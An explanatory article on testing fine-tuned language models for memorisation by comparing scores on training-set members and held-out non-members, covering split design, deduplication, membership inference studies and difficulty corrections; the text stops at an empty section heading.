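# Testing fine-tuned language models for memorisation by comparing members and non-members of the training set

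## What the comparison measures and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train it on a very large general corpus, and many then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as medical questions or legal contracts. The base model is the model just before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model usually does well on the data used to fine-tune it. This may be because it learned how to answer questions of that kind or because it memorised those particular answers.

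A common way to test a fine-tuned model for memorisation is to compare its scores on members, which are test items from the fine-tuning data, with its scores on non-members, which are test items from outside it. An item is one question or text, with its correct answer if it has one. If the model does much better on members, evaluators tend to conclude that it memorised them. If it does equally well on both, they tend to conclude that it generalised, meaning that what it learned carries over to new cases, but either conclusion can be wrong.

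### How fine-tuning works

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows pretraining on a general corpus into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which moves a model towards answers people prefer) and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with example answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each example answer becomes more probable after its prompt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as minimising the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Learning the subject and storing the answers both lower this average, so the formula does not distinguish between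 them.

Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant of fine-tuning that needs less compute. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction, so that the model runs on W + γBA, where B and A are matrices with far fewer entries than W and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Despite its small size, the correction can hold memorised answers. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, which covers most of the cases an evaluator will meet. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned the open model Llama 2 on medical reports of drug side effects and found that memorisation rose with the size of the added matrices before levelling off.

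In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). The scorer may contain the correct answer, but the model receives only a reward, never the answer as text to imitate. Thinking Machines estimates that the reward carries roughly one bit of information per attempt, which is about a thousand times less per token than supervised training supplies when attempts run to thousands of tokens. That is still enough to convey a small answer key. The key to 1,000 four-option questions holds 2,000 bits, and by the same estimate 32 attempts at each question would return 32,000 bits.

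### Probability, loss and confidence

At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.045.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, usually averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, a token at 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 and a token at 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, so a low loss means that the model gave the text a high probability. Researchers often also report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. The three-token answer has a perplexity of about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

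In this kind of testing, confidence is the probability or loss that the model assigns to the correct answer, not the certainty expressed in its output. Confidence can change when accuracy doesn't. For example, if fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct option on a four-option question from 0.40 to 0.95, and that option was already the most probable, accuracy stays the same because the model still picks that option.

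### The comparison, step by step

Suppose a hospital group has a bank of 2,000 four-option exam questions, fine-tunes a model on 1,000 drawn at random and holds out the rest. Using a record of the training data, ideally with the exact wording of every question, the evaluator sorts the bank into members, which were in the training set, and non-members, which were not. The evaluator must also decide how close a reworded copy must be to count as a member. The evaluator then runs the fine-tuned model, and the base model if it is available, on both groups with the same prompt and grading. The accuracy gap is accuracy on members minus accuracy on non-members, and the confidence gap is the same difference in probability or loss. Finally, the evaluator judges from these results whether the model has memorised training questions.

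Invented scores for the hospital's model might look like this:

| | Members | Non-members | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 92% | 70% | 22 points |

The 92% by itself would be very little evidence of memorisation, because a capable model gets many things right that it never trained on. Non-members supply a baseline for how well the model would do anyway. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this baseline for OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They gave it the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens word for word. It succeeded about 24% as often on passages outside its training data as on passages inside it. Someone who tested only the training passages would have counted every success as memorisation. In an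 extreme case they describe, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model then reproduces training text and fresh text at essentially the same rate, so its successes are no evidence of memorisation.

### Memorisation as a counterfactual

The baseline idea has a precise form. Take one question from the bank, say number 417. How much better does the model do on it because it trained on it? Answering that takes two quantities: the expected score on number 417 when the training set includes it, and the expected score when the training set leaves it out. Memorisation of the item is the first quantity minus the second. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this definition for image classifiers, with the probability of a correct label as the score. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language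 Models*, carried it over to text and wrote it as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

A is the training procedure, S is a random subset of the available data, A(S) is the resulting model, and M is that model's score on item x. E is the average over many draws of S and many training runs. The average is needed because training is itself random, and a single run may get number 417 right by luck.

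One model cannot supply both scores in that formula, because number 417 either was in its training data or was not. The other score has to come from a second model. Feldman and Zhang calculate that removing items one at a time takes on the order of n/σ² training runs for n items and a standard error of σ, or about five million runs for 50,000 items and an error of 0.1. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, so that every model counts as a "with" case for the items it received and a "without" case for the rest. Zhang and colleagues did the same with 400 language models per dataset, each trained on a random quarter of about two million documents.

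The memorisation of question x is a(x) − b(x), where a(x) is the expected score on x when training includes it and b(x) is the expected score when training omits it. An evaluator with one fine-tuned model can observe only one of these conditions for each question, so the comparison uses members for the first and non-members for the second. If the training questions were chosen at random, both groups are fair samples of the same bank, and the difference between their average scores estimates the average of a(x) − b(x) over the bank. Medical trials rely on the same reasoning, since no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

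The argument depends entirely on the random draw. If the hospital had trained on the easy questions and held back the hard ones, part of the 22-point difference would come from difficulty rather than training.

The comparison also gives only an average. A gap of 22 points could mean that training on a question raised the chance of a right answer by 22 points for every question in the bank, or that it turned 220 questions in every 1,000 from certain misses into certain hits and had no effect on the rest. The gap is the same in both cases, though they are rather different situations for the hospital.

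A second fine-tuning run recovers some of the detail about individual questions. In a swapped-halves design, the evaluator trains one model on each half of the bank with the same recipe, so that every question is a member for one model and a non-member for the other. The evaluator can then subtract one model's result from the other's on the same question. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a pair gives an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual effect for each item when half the data goes into training. The estimate is noisy because it is subject to random variation in one split and two training runs. The paper also shows that the expected difference, averaged over everything the model trained on, equals the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the loss on unseen data minus the loss on training data.

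### What a good score can rest on

Suppose the question bank asks for the first treatment in anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and the model picks adrenaline. It may have memorised this question and its answer. It may have learned a pattern in the bank, such as that the longest option is usually right, and adrenaline was in the longest option. Or it may have learned that adrenaline treats anaphylaxis, which is the only one of the three that matters to patients. The model gives the same answer in all three cases, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

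Item-level memorisation is doing better on an item because it was in the training set. Distribution-level learning is picking up regularities that run through the whole training set and also help on unseen items of the same kind. Those regularities may be sound, like the pharmacology, or spurious, like the long options. General skill is ability that carries over to questions from a different source, and much of it may date from before the fine-tuning. In the hospital's table, the base model's 55% is mostly general skill, unless the questions were already in its earlier training data, which evaluators call contamination. The rise from 55% to 70% on non-members is distribution-level learning, both sound and spurious. Only the last 22 points, from 70% to 92%, depend on having trained on the particular questions. The member comparison isolates those 22 points but cannot divide up the other 70.

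Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built a dataset that separates recall from rule-learning. Each synthetic job applicant has a file of notes and emails and a portal number. A rule that the text never states determines the number from six details in the file. The rule has five levels of difficulty, from a small lookup table to a formula with modular arithmetic, and the files stay the same across levels. After fine-tuning small language models to produce the number, they tested whether the models still favoured the right one when given only the applicant's name and identification code. At the easiest level the models had learned the rule, and with training stopped at the lowest loss on held-out data they had memorised almost nothing. At the levels where they never found the rule, they memorised more. The training objective was the same throughout, so how much a model memorises depends partly on whether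 it can learn the rule.

Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in ordinary text. Documents that follow a template, such as near-identical notices about new stock options, had low counterfactual memorisation, because leaving one out of training makes little difference when the others remain. Unusual documents, such as a news item in capital letters, had high scores. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a distinction from psychology between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge.

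Memorising an item is not a fault in itself. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorised 32% of the images in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and retrained, accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed a random 32%. Some memorised images were the only examples of a rare type, and storing them helped the model recognise new images of that type. So a gap on the hospital's questions shows that exposure raised the member score, but not that the model failed to learn medicine.

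### Where the comparison comes from

Machine learning researchers routinely compare a model's performance on its training data with its performance on held-out data. A model that does much better on its training data has overfitted. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures overfitting by the average generalisation error, which is the expected loss on fresh data minus the expected loss on the training set.

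Privacy research moved the comparison from whole sets to single records. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether someone who can only query a model can tell if a given record was in its training data. The answer can be sensitive, since being in a hospital dataset, for example, may reveal an illness. The researchers trained a second model to tell members from non-members using the target model's output probabilities, and compared its success with the target model's train-test gap. On a shopping dataset with 100 customer classes, the target model scored 99.9% on training records and 65.9% on new ones, and the attack's precision, the share of records it flagged as members that were members, was 93.5%. On census data the two accuracies were 84.8% and 84.2%, and the attack did no better than guessing. But the gap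 did not fully explain the attack's success. A 50-class version of the shopping task and a location dataset had similar gaps, of 31 and 33 points, but the attack's precision was 86% on the shopping task and 68% on the location data. Yeom and colleagues later proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership to be detectable.

Researchers then began to use membership inference to measure memorisation. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) trained models on half of a dataset of sentence pairs, held out the other half, and measured how well the loss separated the two. They reported the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. They reasoned that a model that had learned a general rule would also give good scores to plausible examples outside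 the training set, so easy separation suggests that the model has stored its training examples. This holds only if the two halves come from the same distribution, an assumption that *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls key to the set-up.

The privacy question and the evaluation question use the same measurements but can have opposite answers. An attacker wants to find out who the members are, while an evaluator already has the list and wants to know whether the score reflects the ability being tested. Suppose the hospital's model had answered 90% of the questions in both groups correctly, with an average probability of 0.99 on the right option for members and 0.85 for non-members. A privacy auditor would worry, because that difference may be enough to identify individual records. An evaluator who cares about accuracy would find no sign that training on particular questions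 had raised it. An evaluator may also need to worry about something that is not a privacy problem. Shokri and colleagues exclude whatever a model reveals about a population as a whole, since a valid model has to learn such things and they apply equally to people outside the data. That is sensible for privacy, but an evaluator cannot make the same exclusion, because a trick like choosing the longest option also applies equally to members and non-members and can raise the score of a model that lacks the ability being tested.

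## How items are sorted into members and non-members

The 22-point gap in the hospital example is meaningful only if the lists of members and non-members are correct. If the model trained on a reworded copy of a held-out question, it will probably do well on that question too. The non-member score then rises and the gap shrinks, so a model that memorised a lot can look like one that generalised. Listing questions as members when the model never trained on them also shrinks the gap.

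### What counts as the same item

The simplest rule counts an item as a member if exactly the same string is in the fine-tuning data. A program can check this quickly, but the rule misses near-copies. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took texts from the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia family of open models, and replaced one token in each with a random one. They ran a membership test that compares the model's loss on a text with another model's loss, and set the cutoff so that the test wrongly flagged 10% of non-members. The test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts, although the model had trained on all but one token of each. Low loss is therefore a poor way to find near-copies, so the evaluator has to compare the texts themselves.

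Cooper and colleagues define membership by similarity. The evaluator fixes a length for the sequences, a distance function d and a tolerance ε. Then, for a sequence s and training data D,

member(s) = 1 if D contains a sequence y with d(y, s) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The distance could be the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. With ε = 0, only exact copies of training items are members. With ε = 5, a question that differs from a training question by three tokens is a member, even if the evaluator kept that exact question out of the training file.

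Counting edits does not catch paraphrases. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, give the example of a test question that asks for "a tool for indicating air pressure" and a training question that asks which weather instrument measures air pressure. The answer to both is "barometer", but the wording has little in common. An evaluator can choose a distance that reflects meaning, but with a loose enough tolerance, all questions about air pressure would count as copies of one another. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers tend to use simple distances and low tolerances, partly because it is hard to build a measure of meaning that picks up memorisation without also picking up generalisation.

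Templated text raises a similar problem. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that features of the base model and the training data predict which sequences a small Pythia model will memorise, with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.999 across six kinds of data. When the researchers left duplicates in the data, text features and duplicate counts alone predicted memorisation well on the datasets where the base model's features did worst. They take this as a sign that duplicated and templated text causes much of the memorisation in conversations and email.

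The low scores that Zhang and colleagues found for templated stock-option notices don't necessarily contradict this, because they measure the effect of leaving out a single notice. Leaving out all the notices could have a large effect. An evaluator who spreads the notices across both subsets is also testing the effect of single notices, and will find almost no gap between members and non-members, however well the model has stored the template.

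*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of membership tests for language models, treats a short sequence, a document and a whole dataset as separate units of membership. Most tests work on sequences of up to 256 tokens, but someone asking whether a developer trained on a copyrighted book wants an answer about the whole book. In an evaluation, the right unit depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. If the hospital's doctors will ask new questions, a reworded training question should count as a member. If they will ask the same 1,000 questions in their own words, the hospital wants the model to cope with rewording, so it may be more useful to count only the exact wording as a member.

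### Ways to divide the items

After choosing the unit, the evaluator must sort units into members and non-members. The common methods differ mainly in how much control they require.

| Split | What it guarantees | What the evaluator needs | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of items before training | Both subsets come from the same distribution | Control over the fine-tuning data | Related items land on both sides |
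| Random assignment of whole groups | The same, and no recorded relative of a non-member is in training | Control over the data, and a record of which items belong together | Unrecorded relatives; fewer independent units |
| Items written or dated after training | The item as a whole was not in training | A reliable cutoff date | New texts reuse old ones; the subsets differ in period |
| Training data before and after a checkpoint | Both subsets come from the same distribution, if the order was random | The saved model, the data and their exact order | Works only during the first pass through the data |
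| Lists guessed after release | Nothing | The released model and public texts | Wrong labels; subsets that differ |

Random assignment is the best starting point, and fine-tuning makes it practical. Wang and colleagues point out that in ordinary supervised learning the evaluator usually has the whole dataset and can choose the partition before training. Outsiders who test a finished model's pre-training data can't do this. A random split can still be uneven by chance. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) guard against this when they fine-tune a model that fills in missing table entries. They remove duplicate records, divide the rest, and check that the two subsets have similar answers. For categorical answers, they require the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions) to be below 0.05.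 If the correct options A to D make up 25% each in one subset and 28%, 25%, 25% and 22% in the other, the distance is 0.03 and the split passes.

Validation items belong on neither list. Developers often save several versions of a model during fine-tuning, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on a validation set. The model never trained on the validation items, but they influenced which version the evaluator is testing. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the effect of this selection across 75 fine-tuning runs. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half of the test questions beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Using validation items as non-members would therefore make the gap between members and non-members look slightly smaller than it is.

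An evaluator who controls the training data can also plant items in it. In earlier work, Meeus and colleagues generated artificial "trap" sequences and hid some of them in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fresh sequences from the same generator served as non-members, so the labels were certain. The model's loss barely separated the two groups when each trap appeared 10 times in training (AUC 0.51) and did somewhat better when each appeared 1,000 times (0.59). However, the traps were stranger than natural text, and the review treats such tests as closer to a worst case than to ordinary data.

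#### Assigning whole groups

Randomly assigning single items fails when the items come in groups of related items. Liang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist*, fine-tuned three small models to turn a chemist's request into an ordered plan of calls to drug-discovery software. Their 1,263 examples came from a set of workflows, and GPT-5.5 had written several differently worded requests for each workflow. When they split the requests at random, the fine-tuned models produced the exact sequence of tools for 93% to 96% of the test requests. When they kept all requests with the same sequence together in either the training set or the test set, the figure fell to between 45% and 55%.

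The second test set does not seem to have been much harder. Before fine-tuning, the same models got between 6% and 9% of sequences right on the first set and between 3% and 13% on the second, counting only outputs in a valid format. The difference was that the models had not seen the second set's sequences in training. They had still learned something that carried over, since their plans contained on average 86% to 89% of the correct steps in the right order. But a comparison of members and non-members under the random split would have found almost no difference, because non-members scored 93% to 96% and members could score at most seven points higher.

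Grouped splitting is easy when the data include group identifiers. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), which describes small models that rewrite AI-edited text in a user's own style, each original paragraph produces several training rows with the same target text. A random split of rows would put the same targets in both the training and test sets, so the researchers split by paragraph identifier, which keeps all rows from a paragraph together. Another option is to keep only one variant of each question, as *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* does to check its results. Both methods depend on the identifiers, and two questions with different identifiers can still ask the same thing, so an evaluator should also search for near-copies across groups.

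#### Dates and guesses

Evaluators who can't control the training data often sort items by date. In their Wikipedia test of OLMo 2, Cooper and colleagues treated passages from entries dated 2021 to 2023 as members and passages from 2024 as non-members. A later date does not prove that the text is new. The model completed only one of the 5,000 later passages with all 50 tokens correct, and that passage turned out not to be a genuine non-member. In a separate test on books, the researchers compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel by the same author that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They had to remove the quoted passages before using the later book as a baseline.

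Mislabelling a training text as a non-member is fairly harmless for Cooper and colleagues, because it raises the score that a text must beat before they will claim memorisation. The same error is a problem for an evaluator who wants to show that a model did *not* memorise, because it hides memorisation.

Outsiders who know neither the training data nor its cutoff date can only guess which texts are members. Meeus and colleagues found that most recent membership tests for language models relied on such guesses, taking likely members from popular public datasets and likely non-members from newer material. On six datasets built this way, a blind classifier that saw only the words of each text often separated the two groups better than the tests that used the model. An evaluator of a fine-tuned model should ask the developer for the training list before resorting to guesses.

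### Why duplicates have to go before the split

Wang and colleagues explain why removing near-copies at the end goes wrong, even though the evaluator can by then see which non-members overlap with the training data. In their example, two very rare documents duplicate each other. Suppose a coin toss sends each copy either to training or to the held-out set. The developer then removes repeats within the training set and deletes held-out texts that also appear in training.

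- If both copies land in training, one survives as a member.
- If they land on different sides, the training copy survives and the held-out copy goes.
- If both land in the held-out set, both survive, because nobody compares held-out texts with each other.

Suppose a developer assigns each copy of a text to the training or held-out set with equal probability, then removes repeats within the training set and any held-out copy that also appears in training. For a text with two copies, an average of 0.75 copies remain among the members and 0.5 among the non-members. The imbalance grows with the number of copies. With five, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that all of them land in the held-out set, so the averages are about 0.97 and 0.16. Widely copied text, such as licences and standard notices, therefore ends up mostly among the members, even though the original assignment was fair. If the developer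 instead removes duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, the one remaining copy is equally likely to land on either side.

Filtering out non-members that overlap with the training data can greatly raise a test's score. Duan and colleagues took held-out texts from the Pile and kept only those with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. On biomedical papers, this raised the AUC of a simple loss test against a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters from 0.51 to 0.78. The increase need not reflect memorisation. Meeus and colleagues found that a blind classifier, which sees the texts but not the model's outputs, also reached 0.78 on the filtered papers, compared with 0.48 on an unfiltered random split of the same source. Duan and colleagues had cautioned that the filter makes the distributions of members and non-members more different.

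When a gentler filter removed only texts with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences, the blind classifier scored near 0.5 on every source except computer code, where it scored 0.68. Researchers who have to filter afterwards can also choose members that match the remaining non-members, as Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) do in *OLMo-Detect*.

#### A split by checkpoint

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem for pre-training data by using the order of training. Pythia's developers removed duplicates from the packed training examples and shuffled them, so the examples the model had processed by a given step come from the same distribution as those it had yet to reach. The researchers took Pythia models saved at step 97,000 of 143,000, over 95% of the way through the first full pass, or epoch. They treated examples from before that step as members and examples from after it as non-members.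 As a check, they trained blind classifiers on four different representations of the text. The AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505, so these classifiers found nothing in the text alone that separated members from non-members.

Six published membership tests, run on five model sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, gave AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above 0.5. The strongest evidence of a signal came from one test on the smallest model, which caught 2.5% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest model, the same test caught 0.6%, less than the 1% expected from guessing.

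These results are weak evidence about fine-tuned models. Duan and colleagues also found near-chance results on most of Pythia's data, which they attribute partly to the size of the training set and to the model seeing each text about once. When they tested models trained for more epochs on smaller datasets, the AUC rose steadily with the number of epochs. Earlier studies that reported successful tests on fine-tuned models had often trained for more than ten epochs. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset, so an evaluator should expect larger effects.

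Besides repetition, the number of rows per training step and the number of training tasks also affect whether memorisation is detectable. Capano and Böhler tested many fine-tuning set-ups of their table model. When each training step used 50 query rows, they detected memorisation in 4.2% of set-ups after one epoch and in 20% after 250. With 512 rows per step, the share peaked at 5.5% around epoch 50 and then declined. Detectable memorisation also largely disappeared when they trained on many tasks at once, as developers of such models normally do.

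The checkpoint method is of limited use in fine-tuning. It requires the data, the saved model and the exact training order, and after the first epoch no unseen examples remain to serve as non-members. An evaluator with that much access can usually hold items out instead.

### Sorting by similarity when the split is already fixed

Sometimes the training and test sets already exist, so the evaluator can only sort the test items by how close they are to the training data. Even published test sets need this check. Hartill and colleagues looked for the closest matches between the official training and test portions of common question-answering datasets and found identical questions in both portions of several, including ARC-Easy, BoolQ and RACE.

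Their method relies on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a test item e and a training item t, the score is

sim(e, t) = 100 × [cos(question of e, question of t) + cos(answer of e, answer of t)] / 2.

Including the answer makes sense because a memorised answer helps only if it is also the right answer to the test question. Hartill and colleagues chose a threshold of 60 by reading the most similar pairs that remained at different thresholds until they found none that a model could exploit. They also dropped any item whose answer shared a word with the answer of its closest training item. That left 652 of 3,277 questions from DROP, a reading test that calls for simple numerical reasoning, and 197 of 1,688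 from ROPES, which tests reasoning about described situations. They call these subsets "unmemorisable", meaning very unlikely to be memorisable from the fine-tuning data.

Comparing such a subset with the items that the filter removed would be unfair, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. The researchers instead scored the same subset with two versions of BART, a small language model. They fine-tuned one on a collection of question-answering datasets, and the other on the same collection plus two synthetic datasets meant to teach numerical reasoning. With the added datasets, the average score rose from 41.7 to 45.5 out of 100 (9.0%) on the unmemorisable DROP questions and from 41.9 to 52.6 (25.7%) on ROPES. The other five datasets showed no significant change.

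Both versions started from the same base model and were tested on the same items, so neither the items' difficulty nor anything the base model had already learned about them can explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the extra data taught something general. The gain was 6.3 points on all the DROP questions and 3.8 on the unmemorisable ones, so close matches may have helped with some of the rest.

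The method has several weaknesses. A person chose the threshold by eye. The researchers had removed every DROP question with a numerical answer, because small numbers match too many training answers, so the remaining questions are an unrepresentative sample of a numerical reasoning test. The score also can't identify misleading training items, in which a similar question has a different answer. Because the design follows only non-members, it shows that the model generalised but doesn't measure how much it memorised.

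### A worked split of 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions, each in five wordings, for a total of 1,000 items, and wants to know whether a fine-tuned model can answer questions it has not trained on. Suppose also that the model gets 95% right on wordings it trained on, 90% on new wordings of questions it trained on, and 50% on entirely new questions.

**The wrong way.** The evaluator shuffles the 1,000 items, trains on 500 and holds out 500. For a held-out item to be truly new, its four other wordings must all be held out as well. The chance of that is

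(499/999) × (498/998) × (497/997) × (496/996) ≈ 0.062.

Only about 31 of the 500 non-members are new questions, and the other 469 have at least one relative in the training set. The non-member score is about (469 × 90% + 31 × 50%) / 500 = 87.5%. The gap between members and non-members is 7.5 points, so the evaluator reports that the model generalises well, even though the model gets only half of new questions right.

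To sort items correctly, the evaluator first builds families of related items. The evaluator groups items by source identifier, then searches by word overlap and by embeddings for relatives that the identifiers miss. Families that contain the same question are merged. The evaluator also removes exact duplicates from the whole collection before assigning any item to the members or non-members.

The evaluator then randomly assigns 100 whole families to the members and 100 to the non-members. If a later check finds that a member and a non-member are near-copies of each other, the evaluator should merge their families and draw again, since deleting the held-out copy would bring back the one-sided deduplication that Wang and colleagues describe. The evaluator should save the final list to a file before training starts.

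A blind classifier can then check whether the two sides differ, but it needs the same care as the split. Cross-validation trains a classifier on some portions (folds) of the data and tests it on the rest. If wordings of one question fall in different folds, the classifier can learn the question's side from one wording and apply it to another, which makes a fair split look badly skewed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a similar problem with a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Its AUC was close to 1.0 even on controls that should have carried no signal, because near-identical activations were in both the training and the test folds. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold removed the leak.

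With this split, the evaluator could train on all 500 items in the 100 training families and find a gap of 95% − 50% = 45 points. It is more informative to train on only three wordings of each question, which gives three groups to compare:

| Group | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings in the training set | 300 | 95% |
| New wordings of the same questions | 200 | 90% |
| Questions from held-out families | 500 | 50% |

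The 5-point difference between the first two rows comes from training on the exact wording. The 40-point difference between the last two rows comes from training on the question in some form, and the random split of single items did not show most of this difference. The held-out families contain only 100 independent questions, not 500, so the estimate for new questions is less precise than the item count suggests.

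## The accuracy gap and how to correct it for difficulty

When members are easier or harder than non-members, an evaluator can correct the accuracy gap by subtracting the base model's gap or by using a swapped-halves design.

### Three estimates from one example

Suppose a developer splits a bank of four-option questions into two halves and fine-tunes two copies of the same base model with the same recipe, model A on half 1 and model B on half 2. The scores below are invented.

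| | Half 1 | Half 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48% | 41% |
| Model A (trains on half 1) | 73% | 60% |
| Model B (trains on half 2) | 66% | 67% |

For model A, half 1 contains the members, so the raw gap is 73 − 60 = 13 points. But the base model already did 7 points better on half 1, which suggests half 1 is easier. Subtracting those 7 points gives a base-adjusted gap of 6. Comparing improvements gives the same figure, since fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points on half 1 and 19 on half 2. Economists call this method difference in differences.

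The swapped-halves gap compares the two models' accuracy on the same half. Model A scores 7 points higher than model B on half 1 (73 − 66), and model B scores 7 points higher than model A on half 2 (67 − 60), so the average gap is 7 points.

An evaluator who had only model B would find a raw gap of 1 point and might conclude that the recipe causes almost no memorisation. Model B's members are the harder half, so its base-adjusted gap is 1 + 7 = 8 points. The raw gaps of 13 and 1 average to 7, and so do the base-adjusted gaps of 6 and 8. The two averages always match, because any difference in difficulty raises one model's gap and lowers the other's by the same amount. The swapped-halves gap can therefore be calculated without the base model's scores.

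### What each estimate assumes

Think of a model's accuracy on a half as the sum of three parts: the model's general ability, the ease of that half (E₁ or E₂), and a boost m if the model trained on those particular questions. For model A, this gives

raw gap = m + (E₁ − E₂)

base-adjusted gap = m + (E₁ − E₂) − (the base model's gap)

and the swapped-halves gap is the average of m over the two halves.

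The raw accuracy gap equals m only if the member and non-member halves are equally easy. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) prove in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that this gap is an unbiased estimate of memorisation when items are assigned to training at random. They note that removing duplicates from only the training set can break this condition.

The base-adjusted gap requires a weaker condition. Without training on the members, accuracy on them would have risen by as many points as it did on the non-members. This condition is called parallel trends. In the example, accuracy on the non-members rose by 19 points, so the method predicts that accuracy on half 1 would have risen from 48% to 67%. Model B never trained on half 1 and scored 66% on it, so the prediction was one point too high and the base-adjusted gap is 6 instead of 7. The method also requires that the fine-tuning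 items had no effect before fine-tuning. If some of them were in the base model's pre-training data and this doesn't show in its answers, the adjustment won't correct for it.

Lesci and colleagues applied difference in differences to the Pythia models, using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences at 96 points in training. They measured the log-probability of each sequence rather than accuracy. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. They did not need to retrain the models because they compared each one with its own earlier versions.

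The adjustment has to cover both members and non-members. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports the change in memorisation rate on fine-tuning data from before to after fine-tuning, in case some of the data had also been in pre-training. That works for measuring word-for-word reproduction of long texts, which a model rarely does by skill. It would be misleading for accuracy, because model A improved by 25 points on its members, but model B improved by 18 points on the same questions without training on them.

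The swapped-halves gap cancels differences in difficulty and in general ability. If model A were 2 points better than model B at everything, the comparison would give 9 points on half 1 and 5 on half 2, and the average would still be 7. The gap doesn't cancel specialisation. If half 1 were all cardiology and half 2 all dermatology, model A would do better on half 1 partly because it had learned cardiology. Both comparisons would overstate memorisation, so the developer should still assign questions to the halves at random.

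The swapped-halves gap also describes the training recipe more than any one model. Lesci and colleagues similarly criticise methods that average over several training runs for measuring memorisation for an architecture and not for a specific model. If the developer releases a third model trained on the whole bank, the 7-point gap is only an estimate of what the recipe does with half the data.

### Correcting for difficulty with other models

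Outsiders often have neither the base model nor a second fine-tuning run. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead estimates difficulty from the scores of other models. It uses a benchmark that the model may have trained on and a reference benchmark, which can be reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, or a different test of the same skill. About 20 reference models answer both. The method finds the suspect model's rank among them on the reference benchmark and looks up the score at that rank on the original benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated effect of contamination is 35 percentage points.

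To test the method, they fine-tuned two small models in many ways on half of each of four benchmarks and used the accuracy gap between the halves as the true effect. Across the 61 usable models, the estimates followed the true effects closely (r² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). The method measures contamination relative to the reference models, so it underestimates contamination if those are contaminated too.

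Three models had estimates well above the measured gap. All three had perfect scores on the questions they trained on, which limited how large the measured gap could be, so the estimates may have been closer to the truth than the gap was.

### When the base adjustment misleads

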